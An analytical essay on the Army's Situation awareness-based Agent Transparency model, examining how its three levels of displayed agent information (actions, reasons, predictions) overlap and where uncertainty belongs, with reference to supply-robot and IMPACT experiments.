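# Conceptual ambiguities in the three levels of agent transparency

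## The three levels and the theories behind them

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model is a scheme for deciding what an autonomous system should show the person who supervises it. Chen, Procci and colleagues set it out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), a technical report of the US Army Research Laboratory. The model belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where an agent is software or a robot that plans, recommends or acts with some independence, and the operator is the person who supervises it or decides whether to follow its recommendations. The model sorts what an agent can display into three levels. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing, Level 2 why it is doing it, and Level 3 what it expects to happen. Designers have used the levels to lay out screens. Experimenters have used them to define the conditions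 they compare, so ambiguity in the levels makes their results harder to interpret.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later paper on the model, describes a screen that illustrates the three levels. The screen is for a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The robot travels on its own towards a rally point, and on the way it may go forward, reroute around an obstacle or seek cover. If it reroutes, the Level 1 information is its position, its goal, its current resources and what it has detected of its surroundings and the squad. Level 2 is the reason for the detour, shown by an icon for the robot's main "motivator", such as time or resources. Level 3 consists of forecasts of the time the robot will need and the resources it will use. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence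 for Its Impact*, describes a version that showed the resource forecast as red blocks beside an icon: one for low use, two for moderate and three for severe.

Chen and colleagues wanted displays like this because operators misjudge agents they don't understand. Operators who trust an unreliable agent too much stop checking it, and those who distrust a reliable one, most likely after too many false alarms, stop using it. Chen and colleagues expect a transparent interface to help operators learn how reliable the agent is, adjust their trust to match (trust calibration), and then make better decisions about when to follow the agent. Trust should therefore fall if the display reveals that the agent is unreliable.

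### What the 2014 definitions cover

Chen and colleagues define agent transparency as a "descriptive quality of an interface", namely how well the interface lets an operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Bhaskara, whose review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group covers the early experiments, instead describes it as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intention. The two definitions are easy to confuse, and Bhaskara later in the same review treats transparency as something experimenters manipulate. Under the first definition, the experimenter sets the transparency of the display and then measures what the operator understands, whereas under the second, transparency is one of the results. The experiments on the SAT model follow Chen and colleagues' 2014 definition.

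Level 1 shows the operator the agent's current state, goals, intentions, and proposed actions. For example, one vehicle-control prototype cited in the 2014 report draws a proposed route as a dashed line on a map. The line turns solid once the operator confirms the plan.

Level 2 gives the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints and affordances the agent takes into account. An affordance here is a feature of the situation that helps the agent, such as a clear line of sight. The report's best example is a screen on which the size of a vehicle's icon shows how soon it could reach a target, and the icon's opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task. An operator who wonders why the agent passed over the closest vehicle can see from the icon's opacity that it lacks the right equipment.

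Level 3 gives the agent's projection of the future: predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and any uncertainty in those predictions. The suggested displays for a planner that manages several vehicles include a timeline showing how long each vehicle will need for its part of the plan, and wide margins around a projected path where the agent is unsure how the plan will unfold.

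### Three sources

The model takes its name from its main source, Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness. Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, divide situation awareness into perception of the relevant elements in the environment, comprehension of what they mean for one's goals, and projection of what they will do in the near future. For example, a fighter pilot perceives several enemy aircraft and their arrangement, comprehends that they are in a known attack formation, and projects how they are likely to attack. A novice may perceive everything an expert does and still fail to comprehend what it means. Endsley's account is now dominant in fields from aviation to human-robot interaction, according to the review *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*.

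Chen and colleagues took from Endsley the idea of identifying what a person needs to know to be aware of a situation, but they applied it only to understanding the agent. Endsley's three stages describe the cognition of someone who understands a whole situation, while the three SAT levels describe what a display must contain for that person to understand the agent within it. The stages and levels are therefore less alike than they look.

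Chen and colleagues also needed an account of what there is inside an agent to display, which a theory of the operator does not provide. They drew on the beliefs, desires and intentions framework, which Rao and Georgeff published in 1995 as a way of describing rational agents. Chen and colleagues name it among their sources without explaining it, but Bhaskara does explain it. Beliefs are the information the agent has about the world. Desires are the goals that motivate it, and intentions are the desires it has committed itself to achieving. The agent updates its beliefs from what it perceives, from messages and from its own inferences, then selects a goal, then carries out a plan. The supply robot might believe that an obstacle blocks the path, desire to reach the rally point on time, and intend to get there by the detour. The definition of Level 1 includes both goals and intentions by name.

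The remaining source is research on trust in automation. Lee and See argued in 2004 that this trust rests on the automation's purpose, process and performance. Purpose concerns whether people are using the automation as its designer intended. Process concerns whether its algorithms suit the task. An operator should know, for instance, whether a vehicle only watches an area or also identifies threats in it. Performance concerns reliability and capability, such as a vehicle's tendency to fail on certain terrain. Lee later proposed that an interface should show all three, along with their history, in a simplified form to avoid overwhelming the operator.

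In discussing interface design, Chen and colleagues place purpose, process and performance all in Level 1, rather than one in each level. They list them as the agent's current goal, its planning and progress, and its current performance. This changes the meaning of "purpose". Lee and See used the word for what the designer built the system to do, which stays fixed through a mission, whereas in Level 1 it means the agent's current goal, which can change during the mission. Bhaskara's review gives both senses without mentioning the difference.

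### Levels that need not build on one another

In Endsley's theory, each stage builds on the ones before it. Endsley and Jones hold that a person achieves projection by knowing the status and dynamics of the elements and comprehending the situation, so a failure at an early stage impairs the later ones. Comprehension can also guide perception. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of how people describe driving scenes on video, reports that one participant first worked out the layout of a road and then recognised its filter lanes while passing them. This complicates the order of the stages, but a person still cannot project a situation they have neither perceived nor understood.

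Chen and colleagues drop the requirement for their own levels. They write that situation awareness is the cumulative result of its stages, "while transparency may not be", and that the three levels may not all be necessary, since "they are simply different aspects". In their example, an operator short of time may need only the proposed action (Level 1) and the projected outcome (Level 3) to make a good enough decision. With the supply robot, that operator would see the detour and the forecast of moderate resource use, but no reason for either. Chen and colleagues present this as a plausible case and report no experiment on it. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that the suggestion was still untested.

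A display can skip a level even though a mind cannot skip a stage, presumably because the agent has already done the projecting. Chen and colleagues similarly note that an agent can spare the operator some complex computation by calculating the chances of success itself. The operator then reads a forecast instead of making one. This makes the example coherent, but it leaves open how much the operator has gained. Someone who knows only that the detour will use a moderate amount of fuel cannot easily revise the figure when the terrain turns out worse than expected, because they do not know what it was based on. By Endsley's standard this is a weak form of projection, though it may be enough for a quick decision.

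The 2018 paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, puts the contrast more strongly, describing situation awareness as the product of hierarchical phases and the SAT model as "three independent levels". It also ties each level to one of Endsley's stages, with Level 1 assisting perception, Level 2 comprehension and Level 3 projection. "Independent" could mean that a designer can display any one level without the others, that no piece of information belongs to two levels, or that each level has its own effect on the operator, whatever else is on the screen. The time-pressure example from 2014 supports only the first reading.

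The paper does not define "independent", and when it later introduces a revised model, it calls the levels "interrelated" because a change of plan alters both the agent's reasoning and its predictions. Both descriptions can be true, since an agent's goals, reasons and forecasts may depend on one another even if the designer displays only some of them. But independence in this sense does not guarantee that the definitions keep the levels distinct, or that an experiment can attribute a benefit to one particular level. This point rests on the wording of the two documents, and no critic of the model appears to have raised it.

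### The experiments and what they measure

Four of the five experiments that Bhaskara reviewed came from three research programmes. The Autonomous Squad Member project, part of a US Defense Department initiative on autonomy, is the source of the supply robot and examines how people keep track of a robot that moves with their squad. RoboLeader is a planning agent that mediates between one operator and a team of robots. In the transparency experiments, it recommends changes to a convoy's route. IMPACT, part of the same initiative, concerns an agent that recommends plans for a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and the operator can accept or reject those plans.

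When an operator must accept or refuse an agent's recommendation, experimenters can score the decision according to whether the agent was right. This scheme comes from signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements. The theory's terms are in brackets below.

| | Agent is right | Agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | Correct use (hit) | Misuse (false alarm) |
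| Operator refuses | Disuse (miss) | Correct rejection |

The rate of correct use is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, and the rate of correct rejection is the share of wrong ones that the operator refuses. Neither rate is very informative alone because an operator who accepts everything scores 100 per cent on correct use and zero on correct rejection, and one who refuses everything does the reverse. High scores on both are the best behavioural evidence of calibrated trust. Chen and colleagues also list a case in which the operator rightly overrides a wrong recommendation but replaces it with another mistake, which they count as an error.

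To measure situation awareness, experimenters use probe questions modelled on the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They pause the simulation and ask the operator what was going on. In the supply-robot experiment, they paused it when the robot met an obstacle. Questions about the robot's status were meant to measure perception, questions about its reasoning comprehension, and questions about the expected outcome projection. These probes closely follow the SAT levels, so the answer may already be on the screen. If the screen displays the robot's reason for a detour and the experimenter then asks for that reason, a correct answer shows that the operator read and remembered the display. It is harder to tell from this answer whether the operator also comprehends the situation in Endsley's sense, by integrating separate facts in the light of a goal.

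Response time is usually the time the operator takes to decide, though the starting point varies. In the RoboLeader experiments, it was measured from when the operator acknowledged an alert to when they chose a route. Workload is the operator's own estimate of how demanding the task was. The experiments that Bhaskara reviewed measured it with a NASA questionnaire, the Task Load Index. Both measures help detect a problem anticipated in the 2014 report: a more transparent screen gives the operator more to read and process. This matters in a firefight, where a display that improves decisions may not help if it doubles the time they take.

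Trust ratings also come from questionnaires. In the first IMPACT experiment, people rated their trust on a seven-point scale, separately for different system functions, such as analysing information and suggesting decisions. Separate ratings can show when an operator trusts an agent's facts but doubts its advice. A trust rating alone does not measure trust calibration, because a rise from four to five is an improvement only if the agent deserves the extra confidence. Otherwise, it is a step towards misuse. Assessing calibration therefore also requires data on the agent's actual reliability, or the rates of correct use and correct rejection.

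## Where plans, reasons and predictions overlap

When the supply robot reroutes around an obstacle, the detour is Level 1, the icon for time or resources is Level 2, and the forecast of resource use is Level 3. The levels are harder to separate in the lists of contents that Chen and colleagues gave for them in 2014. Some kinds of information appear on two lists, and others appear on one list but fit another at least as well. Some of these problems come from loose drafting, and a revision could fix them. The rest come from the way many agents make decisions, so rewording the lists would not remove them.

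### Plans and reasons

Chen and colleagues put the agent's "planning process" in Level 1 and its "reasoning process" in Level 2. The two are hard to separate in an agent whose job is to plan, because planning consists largely of reasoning about what to do. The definition of Level 2 also includes the constraints and affordances that the agent "considers when planning", so a literal reading puts planning in Level 1 and the considerations that go into it in Level 2.

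On a more charitable reading, Level 1 would hold the products of planning (a goal, some candidate routes, the chosen route), and Level 2 would hold the considerations that led the agent to choose. Chen and colleagues call the planning details under Level 1 "rudimentary", giving examples such as routes the agent may wish to take, and they write that Level 1 conveys "the what" and Level 2 "the why". A designer could work with that division, but goals fit it badly, because a goal is also a reason for acting. The supply robot leaves the track because it has to reach the rally point and an obstacle blocks the way. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the 2018 paper on the model, describes a screen on which the robot's goal and the things it has detected are both Level 1 information. An operator can therefore work out why the robot left the track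 without seeing anything from Level 2.

*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), a later Army report on how to draw each kind of information, includes "purpose" in its headings for both Level 1 and Level 2. The Level 2 heading also includes "belief", but in the beliefs, desires and intentions framework, even the obstacle the robot has just detected counts as a belief.

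Facts about the surroundings are also hard to assign to a single level. For the IMPACT planning agent, Chen and colleagues count weather reports and threat conditions as Level 1, under system status. The 2018 paper presents the RoboLeader experiments as tests of Level 2. In those experiments, the words "Dense Fog ahead" were the agent's reasoning, and the "medium" transparency condition added them to the "no transparency" condition. A fog report describes the weather in both systems, but it also becomes a reason when the agent changes the convoy's route because of it.

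The 2014 account of IMPACT hints at a way to separate Level 1 from Level 2. It places the fuel a vehicle has available at Level 1, and the fuel "within the context of the plan" at Level 2. A fact on its own would then belong to Level 1, and would move to Level 2 once the display connects it to the agent's choice. This is probably the best available way to draw the boundary, though it makes the level depend partly on the operator. An experienced convoy commander who sees fog on the map can connect it to a change of route without help. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) notes that people who know a task well can infer what an agent intends from minimal cues, whereas people new to the task need to see its reasoning or its projections. The same Level 1 screen may therefore explain the agent's behaviour to one operator but not to another.

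Chen and colleagues do not apply the principle consistently either. They list feasibility under Level 2, but in their squad robot example, they put the robot's confirmation that its plans are feasible, given its technical capabilities, under Level 1. Judging whether a plan is feasible involves judging how well it suits the circumstances, so by their own principle feasibility should be Level 2 in both places.

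### Reasons and predictions

The phrase "history of past performance" appears in the lists for both Level 2 and Level 3. Chen and colleagues include it first among the things that can convey the agent's rationale (Level 2), and on the next page among the limitations that accompany projected outcomes (Level 3). They may have had two uses in mind, though they do not distinguish them. If a vehicle has crossed muddy ground in nine of its ten earlier attempts, that record may be why the agent chose that vehicle, and it also gives the operator reason to expect trouble about one time in ten. Bhaskara reproduced both lists in 2017 without mentioning the repetition, and no published critic appears to have pointed it out.

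Risk and feasibility are less obvious cases of overlap. Both are on the Level 2 list, but risk is the chance that something will go wrong, a plan is feasible if it can succeed, and the definition of Level 3 includes the likelihood of success or failure. Shaded maps of risk come up in the discussion of Level 3 and again under Level 1, where they show threats to IMPACT's vehicles, so risk appears at all three levels of the model.

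The clearest case is the fuel display that Chen and colleagues suggest for Level 2, because it shows fuel that a plan has not yet used. An array of blocks represents the vehicle's total capacity. Coloured blocks show how much fuel each plan will need, in chronological order, grey blocks show the reserve, and a bright red line marks the point at which the vehicle must refuel. When the agent considers a new plan, more blocks light up to show whether the plan would take the vehicle below the line. Chen and colleagues call these the "projected" fuel blocks. They place the display in Level 2 because it helps the operator understand why the agent chose certain vehicles. But the display relies on a forecast to do this, and in their account of the squad robot they place the analysis of how fast it is using up resources in Level 3.

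Two more of their Level 2 examples also include predictions. A hazard icon indicates that the squad robot may overheat if it crosses rough ground. The size of the vehicle icon shows the vehicle's predicted time to the target, much like the timeline they give as a Level 3 example.

The 2019 report moved some of these items, as the table shows, without commenting on the change.

| Information | Chen and colleagues, 2014 | Cha and colleagues, 2019 |
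|---|---|---|
| The agent's purpose or goal | Level 1 | Levels 1 and 2 |
| History of past performance | Levels 2 and 3 | Level 3 |
| Resources a plan will use | Level 2 (fuel blocks), Level 3 (squad robot) | Level 3 (drone batteries), Level 2 (hazard rings) |
| Trade-offs between alternatives | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Travel time | Level 2 (icon size), Level 3 (timeline) | Level 2 ("faster route"), Level 3 (arrival time) |

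Past performance now belongs to only one level, which is an improvement. Cha and colleagues illustrate Level 3 with a battery display that marks in red the waypoint a drone cannot reach on its remaining charge. The fuel blocks in the 2014 report gave much the same information, so a designer who consulted both reports would find nearly identical displays at different levels.

Cha and colleagues take their entries for travel time from the example of a phone navigation app. Under Level 2, they describe the app reporting a slowdown and suggesting a faster route, and they count this as the app's reasoning. They return to the app's estimated time of arrival when they discuss uncertainty, which they treat as part of Level 3. But the new route is "faster" only because its estimated arrival time is earlier than the old route's, so the Level 2 reason is a comparison of two Level 3 estimates.

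Displays used in experiments had the same overlaps. In the first squad-robot experiment, which Cha and colleagues also describe, the Level 2 (reasoning) display added rings on the map around enemy fire, rough terrain and jammed communications. A red ring meant that the area would hamper the robot's resources, and a green ring meant that it would not. The Level 3 display added a panel forecasting how much of its resources the robot would lose, but the rings had already given Level 2 participants a rough forecast of this.

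In the second IMPACT experiment, a reason and a prediction could differ in little more than wording. One reason on the screen, as Bhaskara quotes it, was "Hawk is the fastest UAV", and one prediction was "Hawk will arrive the quickest". The two statements are not equivalent, since a fast aircraft that starts far away may arrive after a slow one nearby. Still, someone who has just read the first will probably expect the second, so adding the prediction provides less new information than the change of level suggests.

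### When the prediction is the reason

A more careful set of lists would remove some of these problems. It would not help with agents that choose what to do by comparing the outcomes they expect. In the standard account from decision theory, such an agent gives each available action *a* an expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *o* is a possible outcome, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the value the agent places on it. For each action, the agent multiplies each outcome's probability by its value and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. The agent has to make its predictions before it can decide, and they are a large part of the basis for its decision.

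Suppose a robot carries supplies to a squad, and its only goal is to minimise its average travel time. The road takes 10 minutes, but there is a 30 per cent chance of a 20-minute delay, so the expected time is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 minutes. Crossing a field always takes 14 minutes. The robot crosses the field because that route is faster on average. This reason is also a prediction, since it compares the expected times of the two routes. Under the 2014 definitions, it belongs to Level 2 as the reasoning behind the action and to Level 3 as a projection of the future.

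The robot's reason for choosing a route also depends on U, the value it places on each outcome. If the squad needs the supplies within 12 minutes and any later arrival is useless, the robot should now take the road, which has a 70 per cent chance of getting it there in time, whereas the field has none. The choice changes because U has changed, even though the forecasts are the same. Levels 2 and 3 could therefore be kept distinct by putting the agent's values in Level 2 and its forecasts in Level 3.

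The redesigned IMPACT screen does roughly that. It rates two plans on time, sensor coverage, fuel endurance and general capability, with a column for each factor. According to Cha and colleagues, the order and width of the columns show how heavily the agent weighs each factor, which is Level 2, and a circle for each plan slides up or down the column to show its projected success, which is Level 3. This is a much cleaner split than in the 2014 lists, but neither half explains the recommendation by itself. Suppose a simplified agent weighs time at 0.6 and fuel at 0.4 and scores each plan out of ten. Plan A gets 8 for time and 5 for fuel, a total of 6.8. Plan B gets 6 for time and 9 for fuel, a total of 7.2. The agent recommends Plan B even though Plan A is better on the factor it weighs most heavily. An operator who saw only the weights would probably guess, wrongly, that the agent had recommended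 Plan B for its speed.

Another way to draw the line is to put comparisons between options in Level 2 and the forecast for the chosen option in Level 3. "Fourteen minutes" would then be Level 3, and "two minutes faster than the road" would be Level 2. A designer could follow this rule, and it agrees with the 2014 list, which has "trade-offs between alternatives" in Level 2. But Level 2 would then contain predictions by definition. The rule would also require reclassifying the IMPACT screen, where the projected success of both plans counts as Level 3.

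The overlap is much smaller for an agent that follows fixed rules. Consider a drone with the rule "never enter a no-fly zone". It flies around the zone because the direct route crosses it, and this explanation includes no prediction of what would happen if the drone flew through. A display could also show a forecast that the detour will add four minutes. An operator could know the reason without the forecast, or the forecast without the reason, so Levels 2 and 3 remain distinct. Chen and colleagues describe Level 2 as a "constraint-driven reasoning process" and give no-fly zones as an example of a constraint. Their wording suits this kind of agent well, but less so if the rule itself refers to probabilities, as in "never enter an area where the chance of detection is above 10 per cent".

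The supply robot seems to fall between the two. The 2018 paper describes it as ranking competing motivators, selecting an action and then predicting how the action will affect its resources. If the robot works in that order, its displayed forecast cannot be the reason for its choice. Yet a robot that reroutes to save resources must have some expectation of how much each route would use, even if it calculates a more precise figure afterwards. How far the levels overlap thus depends on how the agent works internally, but the model's definitions are the same for all agents. No critic of the model appears to have made this argument in print.

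The same difficulty arises outside the Army's model. A paper in the workshop proceedings *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018) describes another scheme based on Endsley's theory, in which Level 2 covers the agent's immediate inferences from its input and Level 3 covers its predictions of future events. The paper's example of a Level 2 inference, how the weather might affect the availability of an unmanned aircraft, is hard to distinguish from a prediction.

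### The Autonomous Squad Member experiment

If forecasts convey reasons, people who see an agent's forecasts should understand its reasons better. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) reported a relevant experiment, the second with the squad robot, although they did not design it to test the boundary between forecasts and reasons. Participants watched a simulated environment for threats while monitoring the robot through its display. Each participant used four versions of the display, and the experimenters varied the order so that practice would not favour any version.

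The lowest version showed only the robot's Level 1 information. The second added its top motivator, the third its forecasts of time and resource use, and the fourth the robot's uncertainty.

When the simulation was paused for probe questions, participants answered those about the robot's reasons better with the third version than with the second. They also answered questions about the outcome better, and trusted the robot more, with the third version than with either the first or the second. The versions did not differ significantly in workload, usability ratings or answers about the robot's status, and the uncertainty information brought no further improvement.

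The effects were modest. Eta squared, the share of the variation in scores associated with the difference between displays, was .061 for comprehension and .097 for trust. The 2018 paper also gives .066 in its sentence on comprehension, but that value probably belongs to projection. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a study for the US nuclear power industry, describes the effects on situation awareness found in this line of work as small.

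Participants gave better answers about the robot's reasons with the third version than with the second, even though the second already displayed the robot's main motivator and the third added only predictions. An overlap between Levels 2 and 3 would explain this. For example, participants who see that the detour will take longer but use little energy can infer that the robot was trying to save energy, even if they missed the motivator icon.

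Some details of the results fit this explanation less well. Bhaskara, who reviewed a 2016 report of the experiment, notes that no other pair of displays differed on comprehension. The third version therefore did not reliably improve comprehension over the first, which had neither the motivator nor the predictions. The second version did not either, so there is no sign that displaying the motivator helped people to identify it. The fourth version contained all the predictions in the third, but it did not reliably improve comprehension over the second. If predictions convey reasons, they should have done so there too, unless the added uncertainty information interfered. A difference in only one of the six possible pairs of displays is weak evidence.

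The improvement could also have other explanations. Each version kept everything from the one below it, so the third gave participants more to look at. They may also have paid closer attention to the panel because its icons now formed a sequence of goal, motive and result. In the first squad-robot experiment, which used different displays and gave each participant only one, adding predictions (together with uncertainty) made no major difference to situation awareness. None of the four versions showed Level 1 and the predictions without the motivator. That display would have been more informative, because if people using it could still say what the robot was trying to save, they must have learned it from the predictions.

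The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 may also have been unclear in the experiment. According to the 2018 paper, the lowest version showed the "current highest influence on its reasoning". If so, the Level 1 condition already included part of the robot's reasoning, and the motivator added at Level 2 at least partly repeated it, which would help to explain why adding it made so little difference. However, the other two descriptions of the experiment don't mention this item. Bhaskara reports that the lowest version gave only basic information, such as status, a map and resource indicators, and Cha and colleagues report that its summary panel showed the robot's current goal. The "highest influence" was probably the icon for that goal. In that case, the displays may have been more distinct than the 2018 paper implies, but its wording still blurs the two levels by calling a Level 1 goal an influence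 on the robot's reasoning.

### Levels as the operator's questions

A defender of the model could reply that the levels are meant to classify the operator's questions about what the agent is doing, why it is doing it and what will happen next, rather than the information that answers them. One piece of information can then answer more than one question without this being a flaw in the model. For example, the operator can learn from "The field is faster on average" both why the robot left the road and roughly when it will arrive. Chen and colleagues give this reading some support when they pair Level 1 with "the what" and Level 2 with "the why", and when they call the levels "simply different aspects" of transparency. The reading also makes sense of the double listing, since a record of past performance can help to answer both why the agent chose a vehicle and how well the vehicle is likely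 to do.

This works well for a designer, who can go through the three questions and check that an operator could answer each of them from the screen. An item that answers two questions saves space. The fuel blocks are a good display whichever level they belong to, and a designer who included them for Level 2 would not need to add them again for Level 3.

The third question, however, is imprecise. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) word it as what the agent "will do next", which refers to its next action. Chen and colleagues define Level 3 in terms of predicted consequences, and they put intentions and proposed actions in Level 1. Planned actions and predicted consequences are easy to confuse. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* gives a cleaning robot that projects its future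 path as an example of Level 3, and calls this "projecting intentions", but in the 2014 report, a dashed line showing a vehicle's potential path is Level 1. A designer who wants to cover both should ask separately what the agent will do and what is likely to result.

The defence also weakens Chen and colleagues' suggestion that an operator short of time may need only Levels 1 and 3. If the levels are questions, the suggestion is that this operator can do without an answer to "why". But a designer cannot remove that answer just by deleting the items labelled Level 2. A forecast of 14 minutes through the field and 16 by road would remain on the screen as Level 3, and most operators would immediately see the reason for the route. A forecast of 14 minutes with no figure for the road would not show them the reason. Neither display has an item labelled Level 2, but operators would probably make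 different decisions with each if they heard that the field had flooded.

The question reading fails as a description of experimental conditions. An experimenter who compares Levels 1 and 2 with Levels 1, 2 and 3 wants to know what answering the third question adds, but the comparison cannot show that if the new items also help to answer the second question. For example, the robot in the field might have three displays. The first shows the route, the second adds an icon meaning "time", and the third adds the expected times for both routes. People using the third display would surely be better at explaining why the robot left the road. The experimenter would report that Level 3 information improves comprehension of the agent's reasons, when the improvement came from completing the second display's partial explanation. The question reading explains how this can happen, but only if we accept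 that the conditions overlap.

Skraaning and colleagues reached a related conclusion by examining displays. An earlier report in their programme had criticised the model for "ambiguity in content and structure". In 2020 they found that designs presented information specified for one level at "different (or redundant) levels" of the interface. They also found inconsistencies between designs from the same Army laboratory. They object that researchers cannot test the model's predictions until they can establish that a given display expresses the model. They credit Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft with noticing the inconsistencies independently in a 2020 review. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson's *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (2020) reports a similar finding. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' summary, studies differed over which type of information belongs to which level, and this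 may have contributed to their differing results.

These critics examine how researchers have applied the model, but the 2014 lists also seem to be at fault. An experimenter who followed them exactly could put past performance in either of two conditions, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the critics' findings. The same ambiguity appears in how reviewers have sorted the experiments. Bhaskara's 2017 review grouped the conditions into low, medium, high and very high transparency. The high grade could contain predicted outcomes, uncertainty or more reasoning, so adding a forecast could count as the same increase in transparency as adding a further reason. Bhaskara adopted the grades as neutral labels because the studies differed so much, but *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (2024) presents them as a transparency model.

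Experimenters can avoid much of this ambiguity by naming conditions after their contents. "Motivator icon" and "motivator icon plus resource forecast" are clumsier labels than "Level 2" and "Level 3", but using them doesn't require deciding where reasons end and predictions begin. Experimenters can then test which questions each item answers, for instance by showing people one item at a time and asking them what the agent is doing, why, and what they expect to happen.

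## Whether uncertainty belongs to one level or to all

An agent can be unsure of what its sensors have picked up, what the readings mean and what will happen next. In their 2014 definitions, Chen and colleagues mentioned uncertainty only at Level 3, and only as doubt about the agent's projections. Later Army documents treated uncertainty at Level 3 more broadly. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Level 3 "also encompasses transparency with regard to uncertainty", and Cha and colleagues assign the agent's uncertainty to Level 3 without limiting it to predictions. In a 2012 book, Endsley and Jones had instead found uncertainty at every stage of situation awareness.

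### The case for Level 3

The 2018 paper justifies the placement on the grounds that prediction depends on many factors whose outcomes "may not be precisely known". The supply robot's arrival time, for instance, depends on the state of the ground, on enemy fire and on what the squad does next. The robot's forecast combines the uncertainty about all of these.

The operator also has to act on the forecast. Chen and colleagues want the display to help operators decide whether to intervene, and they expect operators to look for other plans when the predicted outcome doesn't match their intent. Since outcomes in complex environments are rarely certain, the operator has to compare the plans' uncertainty as well as their expected results. A soldier who can let the robot cross a field or order it onto the road needs to know how likely the robot is to get through. Doubts that have no effect on that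 likelihood are a distraction. If the robot can't tell whether a wall or a parked truck is blocking the way, and it can't get past either one, finding out which it is won't change the route.

Probability theory takes this argument further than Chen and colleagues do. Let *a* be an action and *s* a possible present state of the world. Then:

P(success | *a*) = Σ P(success | *a*, *s*) × P(*s*)

The agent multiplies its chance of success in each possible state by the probability of that state, then adds the results. Suppose the robot estimates that there is a 30 per cent chance of mud ahead, and that it would get through mud half the time and dry ground 95 per cent of the time. Its chance of getting through is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.815. That figure includes the uncertainty about the mud, so an operator who only has to approve or refuse the crossing doesn't need to see that uncertainty separately.

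Most operators would combine these uncertainties poorly. Chen and colleagues cite research in which even well-educated people fell for "probability illusions" and gave too little weight to possible bad outcomes. Cha and colleagues add that people tend to consider too few possible outcomes and to treat them as equally likely. This is a good reason for the agent to combine the uncertainties itself and show the result, particularly when the operator is under fire.

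### Four kinds of uncertainty

Endsley and Jones's scheme has four parts, as summarised in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US review of research on people working with AI systems.

Data uncertainty comes from missing, old, noisy or conflicting readings, or from unreliable sensors and sources. The supply robot would have it if its scanner returned a faint echo that could be an object or dust.

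Comprehension uncertainty arises when the system combines and classifies its data. The robot may be certain that something is on the track but unsure whether it is a wall or tall grass that it could drive through. A report by Australia's DST Group on displaying uncertainty points out that turning data into a "picture" can introduce errors even when the data themselves are free from uncertainty.

Projection uncertainty concerns future events, which the system predicts from the current situation and a model of how that situation will change. For example, the robot may recognise a truck on the track but be uncertain whether the truck will have left by the time the robot arrives.

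Decision uncertainty is doubt about whether the chosen action will have the desired result. After choosing the detour, the robot may be unsure that it will reach the squad in time. This is close to projection uncertainty, such as doubt about whether the truck will leave, but the robot's choice of route affects when it arrives and not what the truck does. The 2014 definition of Level 3 covers both kinds of uncertainty.

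*An External Cognition Framework for Visualizing Uncertainty in Support of Situation Awareness* (Newton, Fiore and LaViola, 2017) also draws on Endsley and Jones, but describes comprehension uncertainty in terms of the user's confidence. In its example, several sensors together indicate a boat, and the user may question whether the sensors and algorithms can identify boats reliably. The National Academies attribute this uncertainty to the algorithms instead. The distinction matters for transparency because an agent can display only its own uncertainty. A classifier may report 95 per cent confidence that an object is a wall, while an operator who has seen it mistake hay bales for walls is much less sure.

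Endsley and Jones, whose book came out two years before the SAT model, tied data, comprehension and projection uncertainty to the stages of situation awareness. These categories do not match SAT Levels 1, 2 and 3 one to one, because the SAT levels classify something else. In Endsley's theory, whether the object is a wall is a question of comprehension, but SAT Level 2 is about the agent's reasons for acting. Doubt about the wall therefore belongs with Level 1 if the robot displays the wall as something it has detected, and with Level 2 if it displays the wall as its reason for the detour. A designer applying the categories to the SAT model would do better to follow a simpler rule and show each doubt beside the item it qualifies.

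### Where the Army's documents put uncertainty

The Army's own displays and examples do not keep uncertainty in Level 3, or keep Level 3 uncertainty to the future.

| What the operator learns | Present or future | Where the documents put it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot lacks information about cover or signal strength | Present | Level 2 (Chen and colleagues) |
| The weather report behind a plan is old | Present | Level 3 (Chen and colleagues) |
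| The fog report behind a route change is an hour old | Present | Level 2 (RoboLeader) |
| A hazard's exact location is uncertain | Present | Uncertainty condition (squad robot) |
| The robot may use more of a resource than forecast | Future | Uncertainty condition (squad robot) |
| A vehicle's capabilities or travel times are uncertain | Both | Level 3 (IMPACT) |

The missing information in the top row comes from the 2014 account of the squad robot. Chen and colleagues include in Level 2 what they call the robot's metacognition, meaning that it reports the information it needs to perform at its best. Before crossing an area, the robot should work out where it could shelter from enemy fire and notify the operator if it lacks the information to do so. Similarly, a blue cell tower icon means that the robot needs more information about signal strength. Missing data is a standard example of data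 uncertainty, and here it is part of the agent's reasoning.

Elsewhere, the same report places doubts about data in Level 3. Chen and colleagues describe a display that colours each factor in a plan green, yellow or red according to its reliability, which depends on things such as sensor quality and the age of the information. They recommend a similar list for IMPACT and give an out-of-date weather report as an example. The listed factors are those "discussed in level 2", so a factor belongs to Level 2 but its reliability belongs to Level 3, even though the weather report is already out of date when the operator reads it.

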